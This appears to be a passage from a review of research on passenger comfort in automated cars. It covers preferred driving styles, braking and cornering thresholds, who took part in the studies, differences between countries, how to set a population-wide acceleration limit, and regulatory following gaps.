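People felt slightly more relaxed in the replay of their own rainy drive than in the replay of their dry one, though the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that people may have driven more carefully in the rain. A car that copied only someone's dry-weather driving would not make that adjustment.

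The driving situation affected the strength of people's preferences more than their ranking of the styles. On average, the passive car was the most relaxing and the sporty car the least, in rain and dry weather, on bends and straights, and with or without oncoming lorries. The Leeds results were similar. On straight rural roads, people found the aggressive style about as natural as the defensive one but less comfortable, with an odds ratio for comfort of 2.6 in favour of the defensive style. In the tightest village bends, that ratio was 19. These findings support making the default style gentle, and even gentler in difficult places.

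Some complaints were about the car's choice of lane, which smoother braking or steering would not have fixed. In the motorway study, 16 of the 42 participants did not choose the automated car's driving style as one they would want. They gave its choice of lane an average comfort rating of −1.21, compared with 0.21 from those who did choose the style. Some wanted to move left to go faster, and others wanted to move right to follow the rule about keeping right.

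### What a recording of someone's driving leaves out

Some of the disagreement between studies may come from how the driving was recorded. In a simulator that doesn't move, drivers can't feel how hard they are braking or cornering, and Haselberger and colleagues cite evidence that this leads to excessive speed and acceleration. The students tested by Basu and colleagues may therefore have wanted a gentler style than the one in their recordings partly because the recordings were harsher than their everyday driving.

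The lack of motion has the opposite effect on passengers, because a brisk ride doesn't throw them around. This may have made the faster rides more enjoyable for Hartwich's older participants. It can't explain everything, since people also preferred gentle styles in the moving simulators.

People's descriptions of their own driving are a rough but useful measure of how they drive. The Mercedes-Benz employees' descriptions agreed fairly well with their measured styles (rank correlation 0.49). So people may know roughly how they compare with other drivers even if they can't pick their own drive out of four. The employees also thought a passenger would find their driving sportier than they did. If they are right, an exact copy of a person's driving will seem sportier to that person as a passenger than it did at the wheel.

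Vasile and colleagues tried to get around this problem by asking participants to spend the second half of the manual drive driving as they would like an automated car to drive. Their average score was 0.36, close to the 0.38 for their normal driving. Yet after riding in the much more defensive automated car, 26 of the 42 participants chose its style as one they would want, either as their only choice or as one of several. Many evidently found acceptable a style they had not thought to demonstrate.

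This is a problem for software that learns a driving style by copying its user. Basu points out in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* that learning from demonstrations assumes the demonstrations represent the best way to drive. But a recording of manual driving also contains mistakes, habits that compensate for slow reactions, and risks that the driver would not accept as a passenger. The software can't identify from the recording alone which parts the person would want to keep.

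A recording of someone's driving is still useful for comparing people. Someone who keeps long gaps as a driver will probably want them as a passenger too, so a designer can reasonably give that person a longer gap than average. For speed and cornering, a sensible first setting would be a smoother and somewhat gentler version of the person's own driving. The designer can learn how much gentler to make it only from that person's reactions as a passenger.

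## Evidence from rides in real vehicles

Passengers' reactions in a real car on a real road matter most to a designer. These passengers feel the entire motion of a long bend or a full stop, which a simulator can only partly reproduce, and a mistake by the car could injure them. They may also have somewhere to be, so a gentle but slow ride delays them.

Researchers give up a lot of control when they test in real vehicles. Traffic and weather change from one passenger to the next, and a human driver doesn't brake exactly the same way every time. Most research rides also bring passengers back to where they started instead of taking them to a destination.

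### The accelerations of ordinary driving

Recordings of everyday driving show what people in cars already experience. In one study (Feng and colleagues, 2017, cited by de Winkel and colleagues), the 99th percentile of acceleration events was 2.85 m/s². In de Winkel and colleagues' own recordings in The Hague, it was 2.2 m/s². Since 1% of events exceed the 99th percentile, someone who speeds up or brakes 100 times a day will exceed it about once a day.

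On the scale from the moving-platform experiment, a smooth push of either strength would be "Terrible" in any direction, but it seems unlikely that so many people feel terrible discomfort in the car every day. So the platform ratings may be too severe for real traffic, where people can usually see why the car is braking.

Feng and colleagues also reported a 99th percentile for jerk of 2.6 m/s³, but they had first averaged the acceleration over 1 s, which hides sudden jolts. This is close to the 2.94 m/s³ that Hoberock doubted passengers would accept, but it doesn't support his limit because it comes from smoothed driving data rather than anyone's opinion.

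A much larger source is *The Surface Accelerations Reference*, an open catalogue of longitudinal and lateral accelerations from about 3,500 US drivers over 34 million miles. Strong accelerations in these data are less frequent on faster roads, so a single percentile for all roads would hide a large difference between city streets and motorways. A car that braked on the motorway as often and as hard as people do in town would feel unusually rough.

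The same recordings, made between 2010 and 2013, show how closely people follow other vehicles. *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle System Development* (Beale and Ali, 2025) compares age groups on roads with a 65 mph (105 km/h) limit. The paper calls its values "headway", but a forward-facing radar measured the distances, so the values are probably time gaps. The table adds up the paper's figures for the miles driven behind another vehicle.

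| Headway | Share of miles, drivers aged 16–19 | Share of miles, drivers aged 65–69 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.0 s | 25% | 11% |
| Under 1.5 s | 48% | 30% |
| Under 2.0 s | 63% | 46% |

In the simulator experiments, the average person stopped being comfortable at a gap of about 1.7 s, and students rated a 1.0 s gap as "unpleasant". Yet the teenage drivers spent a quarter of these miles closer than that. Either short gaps feel less threatening on real roads, as some earlier evidence suggests, or people often drive closer than they find comfortable.

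Drivers' behaviour is a poor guide to what passengers will accept. Drivers know what is coming and have a steering wheel to hold. In *Passenger Comfort and Trust on First-time Use of a Shared Autonomous Shuttle*, Paddeu, Parkhurst and Shergold cite earlier research suggesting that passengers usually become uncomfortable at lower accelerations than drivers do. Driving data also include misjudgements, late braking and lawbreaking. On the 65 mph roads, the teenagers drove about half their miles at 5 to 15 mph over the limit. Engineers can use such data to check whether a car's movements are unusual, but they need passengers to find out whether those movements are comfortable.

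### Firm braking that passengers liked

Passengers in a real car may accept much harder braking and cornering than the platform ratings suggest. In *Analysis of User's Comfort on Automated Vehicle Riding Simulation* (Mohd Norzam, Karjanto and colleagues, 2022), 30 Malaysian drivers aged 18 to 25 took a ten-minute Wizard of Oz ride on suburban roads in a car with an imitation laser sensor on its roof. The driver aimed for a "defensive" style, which still allowed braking of 1.37 to 3.23 m/s² and cornering of 1.47 to 4.12 m/s².

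Participants still rated the ride as comfortable. On a scale from 1 (very comfortable) to 5 (very uncomfortable), the median ratings for speeding up, braking and cornering were all 1 or 2. However, the ride probably rarely reached the upper ends of the target ranges. Its motion sickness doses were 3.1 m/s^1.5 lengthwise and 6.5 m/s^1.5 sideways, slightly below those of the gentle ride that Karjanto and colleagues tested on a Dutch campus. Participants also sat beside the driver, so they may not have believed that the car was driving itself.

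Mohd Norzam and colleagues tested whether assertive drivers would like this defensive ride less than defensive drivers would. They found no significant difference and concluded that both groups preferred the defensive style. But participants experienced only that style, so the study couldn't show whether they preferred it to another. The researchers also classified participants by their scores on a thrill-seeking questionnaire, without observing how they drove.

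The sample was far too small to show that the groups agreed. The researchers calculated that they had only a 5 to 8% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one they observed. To detect it reliably, they would have needed about 900 to 9,700 participants, depending on the type of movement. These figures also suggest that any difference between the groups was small, but with 15 people in each group, this is uncertain too.

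### One car, two opinions

Passengers who share a ride experience the same movement, which removes one of the main weaknesses of road studies. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Intelligent Vehicle Control with a Prediction Model of Passenger Comfort*, used shared rides to study disagreement between passengers. An experienced driver took 60 people aged 21 to 28 around a test track in China. In about half an hour, each passenger experienced 54 manoeuvres, including turns, lane changes and stops from 60 km/h, and pressed a button after each one to report whether they felt discomfort.

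The researchers found 88 samples in which two passengers disagreed about the same normal acceleration from rest to 60 km/h. In 46 of those, the two disagreed even though they were of the same sex and had similar susceptibility to motion sickness.

Phones attached to the passengers' upper backs recorded faster upper-body sway in those who reported discomfort than in those who didn't. Swaying may cause the discomfort, or people who are already uncomfortable may hold themselves differently. If swaying is the cause, a better seat might help some passengers as much as gentler driving would.

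### At ease but uncomfortable

Some passengers in the Delft interviews found the ride comfortable overall despite the speed bumps. Peng and colleagues report that 23 of the 27 older passengers described feeling at ease, for example relaxed, safe or confident. Passengers also complained about poor suspension and a hot cabin without air conditioning. The researchers drove ten younger people too, but left them out of the analysis because the two age groups were so unequal in size. The interviews therefore can't show whether older passengers feel this combination of overall comfort and physical discomfort more often than younger ones.

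Passengers were calm partly because there was a person in the front. Ten of them talked about the role of the "safety driver", who was actually driving the car. One woman said she wouldn't have been as comfortable without "the man in the car". She might have felt uneasy in a driverless taxi with the same speeds and braking.

The set-up also made the ride less like an ordinary trip. To hide the driver, the researchers covered the front and side views and showed the road on three screens. Twenty passengers mentioned the screens when discussing their comfort, and one said they made him a bit dizzy.

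Discomfort also faded for some people during the 20-minute trip as the experience became less strange. Others stayed alert throughout, and one woman said having to pay attention made her less comfortable. Comfort ratings from a first ride may therefore be lower than those from later rides, at least if nothing goes wrong.

### A slow shuttle

Paddeu and colleagues tested 55 people in a four-seat automated shuttle on a disused British airfield. They rode in pairs of strangers, with a safety steward and a researcher on board. Each pair completed four circuits, two at up to 8 km/h and two at up to 16 km/h, and swapped between forward-facing and backward-facing seats. After every circuit, participants rated their trust and six aspects of comfort from 0 to 10.

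Average trust was 8.3 to 8.7 in three of the four conditions but fell to 6.7 when people travelled backwards at the higher speed. Average comfort ranged only from 6.35 to 6.60. The paper's discussion states that facing backwards reduced comfort, but the results don't support this, since average comfort was lowest when people faced forwards at the higher speed.

The comfort score may have hidden a real effect of speed because it averaged ratings of seating, noise, acceleration, vibration, temperature and personal space, most of which have little to do with a difference of 8 km/h. If the higher speed had lowered the ratings for acceleration and vibration by 1.5 points each, the average would have dropped by only 0.5. Participants did complain about the motion, calling the changes of direction "jerky", "abrupt" and "too harsh". Surprisingly, these complaints were more noticeable at the lower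 speed. The software was still under development, so driving slowly didn't guarantee a smooth ride.

Many participants preferred 16 km/h even though they trusted the shuttle less at that speed, and described the slower ride as "boring". Paddeu and colleagues suggest that people may accept feeling less safe in order to travel faster. They also cite Swiss and German trials in which passengers criticised slow shuttles, in the Swiss case because they affected other traffic. Passengers with a train to catch would probably mind a slow ride more than these participants, who were circling an airfield.

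When participants were asked about comfort affected their ratings more than speed did. Comfort averaged about 6.5 after each circuit but 7.5 in the final questionnaire, although according to the paper both used the same factors and scale. By the final questionnaire, participants had left the hot cabin and its intrusive warning sound, and they may have been judging the experience as a whole. A taxi company that asks for a rating after the trip could similarly miss discomfort passengers felt during it.

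### Hesitating at junctions

Passengers also judge whether a vehicle's decisions make sense. *Driving Style* (Oliveira, Proctor and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 43 employees of a car manufacturer, who rode alone in small automated pods inside a warehouse laid out like a town centre. For 22 of them, the pod slowed at every junction and crept forward, as a human driver does to see round a corner. For the other 21, it drove as if it already had data on the other pod's position, either stopping before that pod came into view or going through without slowing.

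After each of four short trips, participants completed a trust questionnaire scored from 12 to 84. Average trust rose from 59 to 67 in the human-like pod and from 63 to 69 in the machine-like one. The difference between the styles was not significant, but the groups were so small that the test had only about a 25% chance of detecting a difference of the size observed. The questionnaire didn't measure comfort, so the result can't show which style was more comfortable.

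The interviews are more informative. Some people found the creeping reassuring, while others thought it odd that a machine with all-round sensors needed to edge out. The machine-like pod puzzled people when it stopped for something they couldn't see. Some passengers might have liked either style better if the pod had explained what it was doing.

Passengers in both groups complained about sharp turns, especially in the machine-like pod. In a University of Warwick summary, Oliveira said that speed and path need fine control but that the vehicle should still be assertive. A car can do both, for example by entering a junction promptly while turning the wheel gradually.

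### What an operator can measure

A company with a fleet on the road can collect data from far more rides than any of these researchers. The simplest method is to ask customers for a rating after each trip. A low score may reflect a long wait, a dirty seat or a bad drop-off point, so the company has to ask separately about the driving to learn about comfort.

Trained raters can ride the same route with two versions of the software and describe exactly what was wrong. However, the milder ratings from transport workers in the 1972 transit tests suggest that trained raters' judgement may drift from that of ordinary customers. Raters are therefore more useful for finding harsh moments than for estimating how many customers will object to them.

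With body measurements, passengers would not have to be asked about their comfort, but heart recordings have been disappointing so far. In the Dutch campus rides, Karjanto and colleagues could not accurately predict comfort ratings from heart recordings. In the Malaysian study, average heart rate differed before, during and after a ride that passengers rated as comfortable. A change in heart rate may show only that someone is excited or has started a new activity.

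Posture looks more promising. Xu and colleagues built two models that predicted whether passengers would report discomfort from their movements, sex, susceptibility to motion sickness and the type of manoeuvre. The models were right in 87% and 89% of cases, but the significance of those figures depends on how often passengers reported discomfort. If only 15% of the answers had reported discomfort, a model that always predicted comfort would have been right 85% of the time.

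### Driving profiles and regulators

Some cars let the user choose a driving style. Tesla has offered several profiles in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a system that steers and controls speed while a driver supervises. In October 2025 it added a slow profile called Sloth and another called Mad Max, which drove faster and changed lanes more often than the existing Hurry profile. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said it was in contact with Tesla to gather information, and that the driver remained responsible for obeying traffic laws.

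In 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars to remove a function that let them roll slowly through some stop signs. The function was part of some driving profiles. Many human drivers also roll through stop signs, and some passengers may prefer this to a full stop, but it is illegal.

A company could learn something about people's preferences from the driving profiles they choose, but not their comfort thresholds. Someone may choose a fast profile to save time and still dislike the way it brakes. Others may keep the default setting.

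### The riders who don't come back

People who dislike a ride can stop using the service, and their opinions then disappear from its ratings. Suppose 800 people like a robotaxi's driving and give it 4.8 stars, while 200 find it uncomfortable and give it 3.0. The average is 4.44. Over the next few months, the satisfied customers each take ten more rides and the others each take one. If nobody changes their mind, the average for those later rides is 4.76.

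The rating has risen even though the driving hasn't improved, because the one in five people who disliked the ride account for only about 2% of the later trips. A company could even raise its rating by making its cars brake harder, if the change caused the most sensitive passengers to stop riding.

Research rides have a similar problem because participants have to volunteer. Paddeu and colleagues recruited partly from people who had already taken part in research on automated vehicles. In Delft, one volunteer who used a walking frame couldn't take the ride. People who are afraid of automated cars, get carsick easily or have trouble getting into the vehicle are likely to be missing from such samples.

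Ratings can also rise because individual passengers' opinions improve. In the pods, trust rose over four trips although the driving style stayed the same. To separate growing familiarity from the loss of unhappy customers, a company would have to follow the same people from their first ride and count each person once, however often they travel. It would also have to contact those who stopped riding and ask why, since some will have left because of the price or the waiting time.

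## Differences between people and countries, and limits set for a population

Many studies don't include people who are anxious, get carsick or have a disability. A limit taken from healthy students would still serve most people reasonably well if other groups had similar comfort thresholds. Posture clearly affects these thresholds, but the evidence on age, sex and body size is limited.

### Age, sex and body size

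Before the simulator drives, Beggiato and colleagues asked their 28 participants, aged 20 to 72, about a wide range of personal characteristics. The researchers then correlated the answers with each person's average discomfort in each of four drives. A negative correlation means that people with higher scores on a characteristic tended to feel less discomfort.

| Characteristic | Rank correlation with discomfort | Drives with a significant result |
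|---|---|---|
| Trust in automated vehicles | −0.24 to −0.53 | 2 of 4 |
| Being male | −0.25 to −0.41 | 1 of 4 |
| Age | −0.22 to −0.35 | none |
| Interest in technology | −0.12 to −0.31 | none |
| Assertive driving style (self-described) | −0.03 to −0.28 | none |
| Willingness to use an automated vehicle | −0.02 to −0.25 | none |
| Distance driven per year | −0.09 to 0.09 | none |

Beggiato and colleagues conclude that discomfort seems to be higher among young women who drive defensively, are less interested in technology and trust automation less. The evidence for this is weak, since only 3 of the 28 correlations were significant and the researchers didn't analyse the characteristics together. But a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about two times in three, so the 25 non-significant correlations don't show that the groups are alike.

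Trust may explain the correlation between age and discomfort. Older participants trusted automated vehicles more (a correlation of 0.54), and holding trust constant with the standard formula shrinks the correlation between age and discomfort to between 0.01 and −0.18. The simulator didn't move, so these results concern unease about what the car might do. Peng and colleagues interviewed older passengers partly because earlier research suggested they might be more prone to discomfort. That could fit the simulator results if older people worry less about the car but suffer more from its bumps.

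De Winkel and colleagues couldn't explain why people reacted differently to jerk by their height, weight, age or sex. The correlation was 0.34 for height, 0.02 for weight and −0.17 for age, and the p-value for sex was 0.27. With 23 participants, the true correlation with height could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7. The result for age is even less informative, because most participants were in their twenties or early thirties.

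In *Research on the Comfort of Vehicle Passengers Considering the Vehicle Motion State*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) compared the comfort of men and women in a real car. A trained driver drove 19 women and 17 men around a test track in China, three at a time. Each passenger judged nine accelerations to 60 km/h, nine stops from that speed and 18 turns, pressing a button to report whether each was uncomfortable.

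The effect of sex depended on the manoeuvre and on the analysis. In turns, women reported discomfort more often than men, but a second analysis found no difference in the sideways acceleration the two groups accepted. In braking, sex didn't help to predict discomfort, but the second analysis found that women accepted significantly less deceleration. When the car sped up, neither analysis found a clear difference. Women complained at an average acceleration of 0.144 and men at 0.160, apparently in g (about 1.4 and 1.6 m/s²), a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.40).

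People prone to motion sickness objected more often when the car sped up or braked, but not detectably more often in turns. All these comparisons use 1,296 answers from only 36 people. The tests seem to have treated every answer as independent, and if so, the significant differences are less certain than they look.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model to predict the answers. It was right 79% of the time when it used only acceleration and jerk, and 84% when it also used each passenger's sex and susceptibility to motion sickness, a difference of about ten predictions in a test set of 207. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so most of the model's accuracy came from the car's motion, and the passenger data added little.

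Individuals differ in ways these categories don't capture. On the moving platform, 12 of the 23 participants found backward pushes less comfortable than forward ones, but 6 found them more comfortable. An extra 1 m/s² worsened the median participant's rating by 2.4 labels, and the effects for the middle half of participants spanned 1.1 labels.

Studies of personality have produced mixed results. In the Leeds simulator, people with high and low scores for sensation seeking both found the defensive style most comfortable. *Analysis of Cross-Cultural Trust and Vehicle Operation Metrics for Self-Driving Cars* (Tolbert and Nojoumian, 2026) reports that Bellem and colleagues found no significant effect of personality on preferences for automated driving. But Haselberger and colleagues found that people's own driving-style traits, measured by questionnaire, affected how well and how safe they felt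 in the automated rides. That may be a reason to offer different driving styles, but it doesn't show that people with different traits have different acceleration thresholds.

### Posture and disability

Posture has a clearer effect, and it can change during a single trip. Passengers on Swedish trains tolerated the most acceleration when seated. *An eco-driving approach for ride comfort improvement* (2025) cites the argument that cars can have a higher limit than trains and buses, close to 2 m/s², because they carry only seated passengers. A higher limit for cars makes sense, but the figure needs evidence from car passengers. On the moving platform, where everyone sat belted in a car seat, a smooth push of 2 m/s² was rated "Very bad" or worse in every direction.

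The direction makes sense, but the value needs evidence from people in cars. On the moving platform, where everyone sat belted in a car seat, a smooth acceleration of 2 m/s² was rated "Very bad" or worse in every direction.

An automated bus needs a lower limit, at least until everyone has sat down. *Sensing discomfort of standing passengers in public rail transportation systems* (2017) logged standing passengers' discomfort as trains in Singapore sped up and braked, and recordings like these could help to set that limit.

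There is almost no evidence about comfort thresholds for disabled passengers. The experiments on braking, cornering and following distance give no separate thresholds for people with chronic pain, a weak neck or poor balance, or for people who travel in a wheelchair. The European railway standard EN 12299, which converts a train's motion into comfort scores, has a similar gap. Its scales are valid for "people of good health", according to BSI's *Railway applications ride comfort for passengers measurement and evaluation*. Someone who is already in pain may object to a movement that others barely notice, but nobody has measured how much weaker the movement would have to be for that person to accept it.

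### Who took part

The people in these studies have a lot in common with each other and less with the public.

| Study | Participants | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| de Winkel and colleagues | 23 | University staff and students, average age 29 |
| Wang and colleagues | 36 | Students, average age 24 |
| Xu and colleagues | 60 | People aged 21 to 28 |
| Siebert and colleagues (2014) | 33 | Students |
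| Mohd Norzam and colleagues | 30 | Drivers aged 18 to 25 |
| Vasile and colleagues | 42 | Mercedes-Benz employees |
| Peng and colleagues (Delft) | 27 | People aged 61 to 88, 93% with higher education |

Wang and colleagues give an age range of 21 to 66, but the upper figure is probably a misprint. A single 66-year-old would have raised the standard deviation of the ages above 7 years, but they report 3.8.

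Young volunteers are not always more tolerant than other people, so a designer can't correct for relying on them just by lowering the limit a little. In the simulator drives of Beggiato and colleagues, younger people reported slightly more discomfort than older people. Nobody knows which way the bias runs for braking or cornering, so a safety margin might be too small, or might slow the car for no benefit.

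### Does tolerance differ between countries?

To compare tolerance between two countries, researchers would have to give passengers in both the same ride. We found no study that does this, with either the same physical motion or the same recorded drive, though one may exist.

Two separate Wizard of Oz experiments, one on a Dutch campus and one on Malaysian roads, happened to use the same target range for gentle braking, and both groups found the gentle ride comfortable. The roads and questions differed, however, so the results can't show whether one group was more tolerant than the other.

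Most cross-cultural research on automated vehicles is about topics other than passenger comfort. Edelmann, Stümper and Petzoldt (2021) studied how far people in different cultures accept the decisions automated vehicles make. *Comparing implicit communication via longitudinal driving dynamics* (Ehrhardt, Merat and colleagues, 2024) cites that work as evidence that culture influences how people see automated driving. But a passenger can agree with a car's decision to give way and still dislike how hard it brakes.

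Ehrhardt and colleagues ran matching simulator experiments with 27 people in the UK and 32 in Germany. Participants met another car at motorway slip roads and rated it when it sped up, kept its speed or slowed down as the two came together. When participants were on the motorway, both groups preferred the joining car to slow down. When participants were joining the motorway, the Germans rated a slowing car as the most cooperative, while the British had no clear favourite. The time gaps people left when merging didn't differ significantly between the countries, though the difference was close to significant for cars labelled as automated (p = 0.059).

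These participants were drivers judging another car's behaviour, so the results are weak evidence about passenger comfort. The study also can't isolate the effect of culture, because the two groups drove on opposite sides of the road, on different slip roads, under different speed limits and in different simulators. The British group also had a less positive attitude to automated driving, averaging 4.3 out of 7 compared with 5.3 in Germany. Ehrhardt and colleagues therefore analysed the countries separately.

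Other comparisons are less directly about passengers. *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues, 2024) found that Australian pedestrians took fewer risks than Spanish ones in front of an automated car. In *Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Effects of Explanations on Drivers' Trust*, Robert, Du and Yang (2022) showed 118 people videos to find out how a car's explanations affected trust and anxiety.

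Tolbert and Nojoumian surveyed people in three countries about how they would want an automated car to drive. They scored the answers from 0 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive).

| | United States | Germany | Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 | 66 | 41 |
| Own driving | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Preferred automated driving | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

The Panamanians wanted a more cautious car than the other two groups, and the difference largely remained after the researchers allowed for demographics. But most of the Panamanians were recruited through local contacts and most of the others through an online platform, so the samples may have differed in other ways. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, country accounts for only about 7% of the variation in preferred style, and the rest is among people in the same country.

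Surveys like this measure opinions, which can be a poor guide to discomfort. In simulator drives run by Beggiato and colleagues, people's willingness to use an automated vehicle accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in how they ranked for discomfort. A country where people are keen on automated cars could therefore still have many passengers who dislike firm braking.

Reports of carsickness also differ between countries. In the survey of 4,479 people mentioned earlier, 46% had been carsick in the previous five years, but Wang and colleagues note that the figure for China was 61.7%. Chinese passengers may be more sensitive to motion, or they may travel more often as passengers or in heavier traffic. Wang and colleagues also cite a forecast by Schoettle and Sivak that 6 to 10% of Chinese passengers would get sick in fully automated cars, compared with 4 to 7% in the UK. That forecast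 also reflects what people would do during the ride, such as watching television, so it doesn't show a difference in tolerance of motion.

If passengers in two countries rated the same ride differently, rating habits might be the reason. *Defining, measuring, and modeling passenger's in-vehicle experience and acceptance of automated vehicles* (2023) describes response style, a tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the question. People who avoid the ends of a scale could seem more tolerant than people who use them. Asking passengers to choose between two rides would reduce this problem.

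Traffic norms could also affect comfort, for instance if a car leaves a gap that local drivers would fill. To test tolerance of motion on its own, researchers could repeat the moving-platform experiment in both countries with participants' eyes closed. Until someone does, there is no good reason to set different acceleration limits for different nationalities.

### From thresholds to a population limit

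The Swedish rail thresholds show how to calculate a population limit. For sideways acceleration, 20% objected at 0.84 m/s² and 50% at 1.18 m/s². Suppose that passengers' personal thresholds follow a normal curve, the familiar bell shape. The centre of the curve is then 1.18 m/s². In any normal curve, 20% of values lie more than 0.842 standard deviations below the centre, so the standard deviation is:

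(1.18 − 0.84) / 0.842 = 0.404 m/s²

Only 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the centre, so the limit that satisfies 95% of passengers is:

1.18 − 1.645 × 0.404 = 0.52 m/s²

A car limited to 0.52 m/s² would have to take a bend with a 50 m radius at 18 km/h, compared with 28 km/h at 1.18 m/s². A quarter-turn would take about 5 s longer at the lower speed.

The 0.52 m/s² figure depends heavily on the assumed curve, and two data points can't show whether the curve's shape is right. A logistic curve through the same points has slightly fatter tails and gives 0.46 m/s². A log-normal curve, which rules out thresholds below zero, gives 0.61 m/s². The filtering problems with the Swedish data add uncertainty, so 0.52 m/s² is an illustration and not a recommended limit for cars.

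It also matters whether the 5% refers to people or to occasions. If the same 5% of passengers object to every bend, 5% will object during a trip with 20 bends. If each passenger has an independent 5% chance of objecting to each bend, 64% will object at least once on the same trip. The Swedish percentages are shares of reports, so they can't show which case is closer to the truth.

A limit can also meet its overall target and still fail a particular group. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 passengers, 100 have a condition that makes cornering painful. If 32 of those 100 find the limit uncomfortable, along with 18 of the other 900, the total is 50, or 5%. The limit satisfies 95% of passengers but leaves nearly a third of the sensitive group uncomfortable.

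### Limits from very small samples

Engineers often apply one limit to everyone without working out what share of passengers it satisfies. Wang and colleagues describe one system that treats braking at 4 m/s² as comfortable and another that limits sideways acceleration to 0.15 g (1.47 m/s²), with no allowance for differences between passengers.

In *Development of Smartphone Application for Evaluation of Passenger Comfort*, Machaj, Brida and colleagues (2019) had five passengers ride along the same stretch of road at different paces and mark the acceleration that made them uncomfortable. To satisfy most passengers, the researchers used the lowest answer in each direction as the limit, which was 5 m/s² for speeding up and 0.75 m/s² for cornering.

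If the five people were a random sample, an average of one person in six would have a threshold below the lowest of their answers, whatever the distribution of thresholds. It would take the lowest answer from a random sample of 59 people to be 95% sure that no more than 5% of passengers would object. The 5 m/s² limit is also far above the accelerations people usually experience in cars, so uncomfortable starts would rarely exceed it.

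### The case for one limit

A population limit can be used from a passenger's first ride, before the car has any data on their preferences. It also suits a shared vehicle, where strangers with different preferences experience the same braking. Engineers can check whether a car meets the limit from recorded or simulated motion, before anyone rides in it.

Railways already have a measure of this kind. Kufver, in *EN standard 12299 for evaluation of ride comfort for rail passengers*, explains a formula for sideways jolts on straight track and in steady curves. Researchers derived it from the votes of passengers on test rides, and it predicts the percentage who would call a jolt "uncomfortable" or "very uncomfortable":

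*P* = 16.62*p* + 27.01*m* − 37.0

Here *m* is the average sideways acceleration and *p* is the difference between its highest and lowest values during the jolt, both in m/s². A negative result counts as zero. If *m* and *p* are both 1.0 m/s², the formula predicts that 6.6% of passengers will object. Car makers can't reuse these numbers, because the standard covers only trains and leaves out discomfort from speeding up and braking. But they could fit a similar formula to car passengers' answers and then choose the percentage they were willing to accept.

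The main objection to a single limit is that it protects a few people by making most travel more gently, and so more slowly, than they need to. Whether that is fair is partly a moral question. Kufver notes that railway research still lacks a monetary value for comfort. Without one, it is hard to say whether 95% is a better target than 90% or 99%.

A single score can also leave out the roughest moments. Another method in the railway standard divides a five-minute run into 60 five-second intervals and, for each direction of motion, uses only the fourth-highest vibration value. Kufver points out that three of the intervals could be three times as rough without changing the score. A passenger would probably remember those 15 seconds. A limit on peak acceleration would not prevent motion sickness either.

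These objections are good reasons to use more than one limit, for example a lower one while people are standing and a separate one for motion sickness. But a car still needs a default limit for when it has no information about its passengers.

### Checking a population limit

A company that adopts a population limit should state in advance what share of passengers it expects to object, and then test that prediction on the road. It needs a sample that resembles the people who will use the service, including those who rarely volunteer for research. The number of passengers required to measure a 5% complaint rate to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, is:

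1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 460

The 460 answers have to come from 460 different people. If 46 passengers took ten rides each, the company would also have 460 answers, but one person's answers tend to be alike. If the correlation between answers from the same person were 0.5, the 460 answers would give about as much information as answers from 84 different people.

Even 460 people are too few to check every group. A group that makes up 10% of passengers would contribute only 46 people, enough to measure its complaint rate to within about 6 percentage points. The company should recruit extra people from groups it has reason to worry about, such as older or disabled passengers, and publish each group's rate as well as the overall rate. It has to give the extra recruits less weight in the overall rate so that they don't distort it.

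A company operating in several countries also has to check that its question means the same thing in each language. Tolbert and Nojoumian, for example, used software to translate their survey into German and Spanish, asked native speakers to review the translations, and then tested whether the answers fitted together in the same way in all three countries. Four of their five scales passed. The fifth, on cautious driving, passed only when they allowed one question, about signalling at night, to work differently from country to country. They acknowledge that passing the test doesn't prove a translation is exact. If a scale fails, its averages may not be comparable between countries.

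On the road, passengers should answer the same yes-or-no question soon after the manoeuvre, because waiting for them to complain would miss most mild discomfort. If the true rate is 5%, about 23 of 460 passengers should report discomfort, and anything from 14 to 32 would be consistent with the prediction. A result in that range would support the limit but not the curve used to set it. To test the curve, the company could have a second group of 460 ride at a higher limit. With the Swedish thresholds, for example, about 92 should report discomfort at 0.84 m/s².

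## Limits in regulations and technical standards

A regulatory limit binds every manufacturer and can take years to change, whereas a company can change its own population limit whenever too many passengers complain. In much of the world, including Europe and Japan, a manufacturer can't sell a new vehicle model until an authority approves it, and a model that breaks a binding limit fails approval.

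Most of the acceleration, jerk and time-gap values in regulations for automated driving are meant to prevent collisions or to let a driver take over the steering, although they look like comfort limits. A car can therefore comply with all of them and still be unpleasant to ride in.

### Keeping clear of other vehicles

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways and similar roads at up to 130 km/h without constant supervision by the driver, who must still take over when the system signals. Up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must keep a minimum time gap that grows with its speed.

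| Speed | Cars and vans | Buses and lorries |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 km/h | 1.0 s (2.0 m) | 1.2 s (2.4 m) |
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s (6.7 m) | 1.6 s (8.9 m) |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s (15.6 m) | 2.0 s (22.2 m) |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s (26.7 m) | 2.4 s (40.0 m) |

Above 60 km/h, each country's traffic rules determine the distance.

The stated purpose of the minimum following gap is to avoid a collision, so it protects the people in both vehicles, but it is too short for many passengers to feel comfortable. At 50 km/h the minimum for a car is 1.5 s, while the average participant in the 2017 experiment by Siebert and colleagues stopped being comfortable at 1.71 s. If comfort thresholds follow a bell curve with that experiment's standard deviation of about 0.7 s, roughly 60% of people would want a longer gap than the regulation requires.

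When another car cuts in and shortens the gap, the regulation requires the system to restore it "without any harsh braking", but sets no numerical limit for harsh braking. The stated reason is traffic flow rather than passenger comfort. If each driver brakes harder than the one in front, a small slowdown grows as it passes back along the line of cars.

A gentle recovery also leaves passengers close to the other car for longer. If a car cuts in 11 m ahead at 50 km/h, restoring the required 20.8 m gap takes about 7 s at a speed difference of 5 km/h. Passengers who dislike short gaps may prefer firmer braking.

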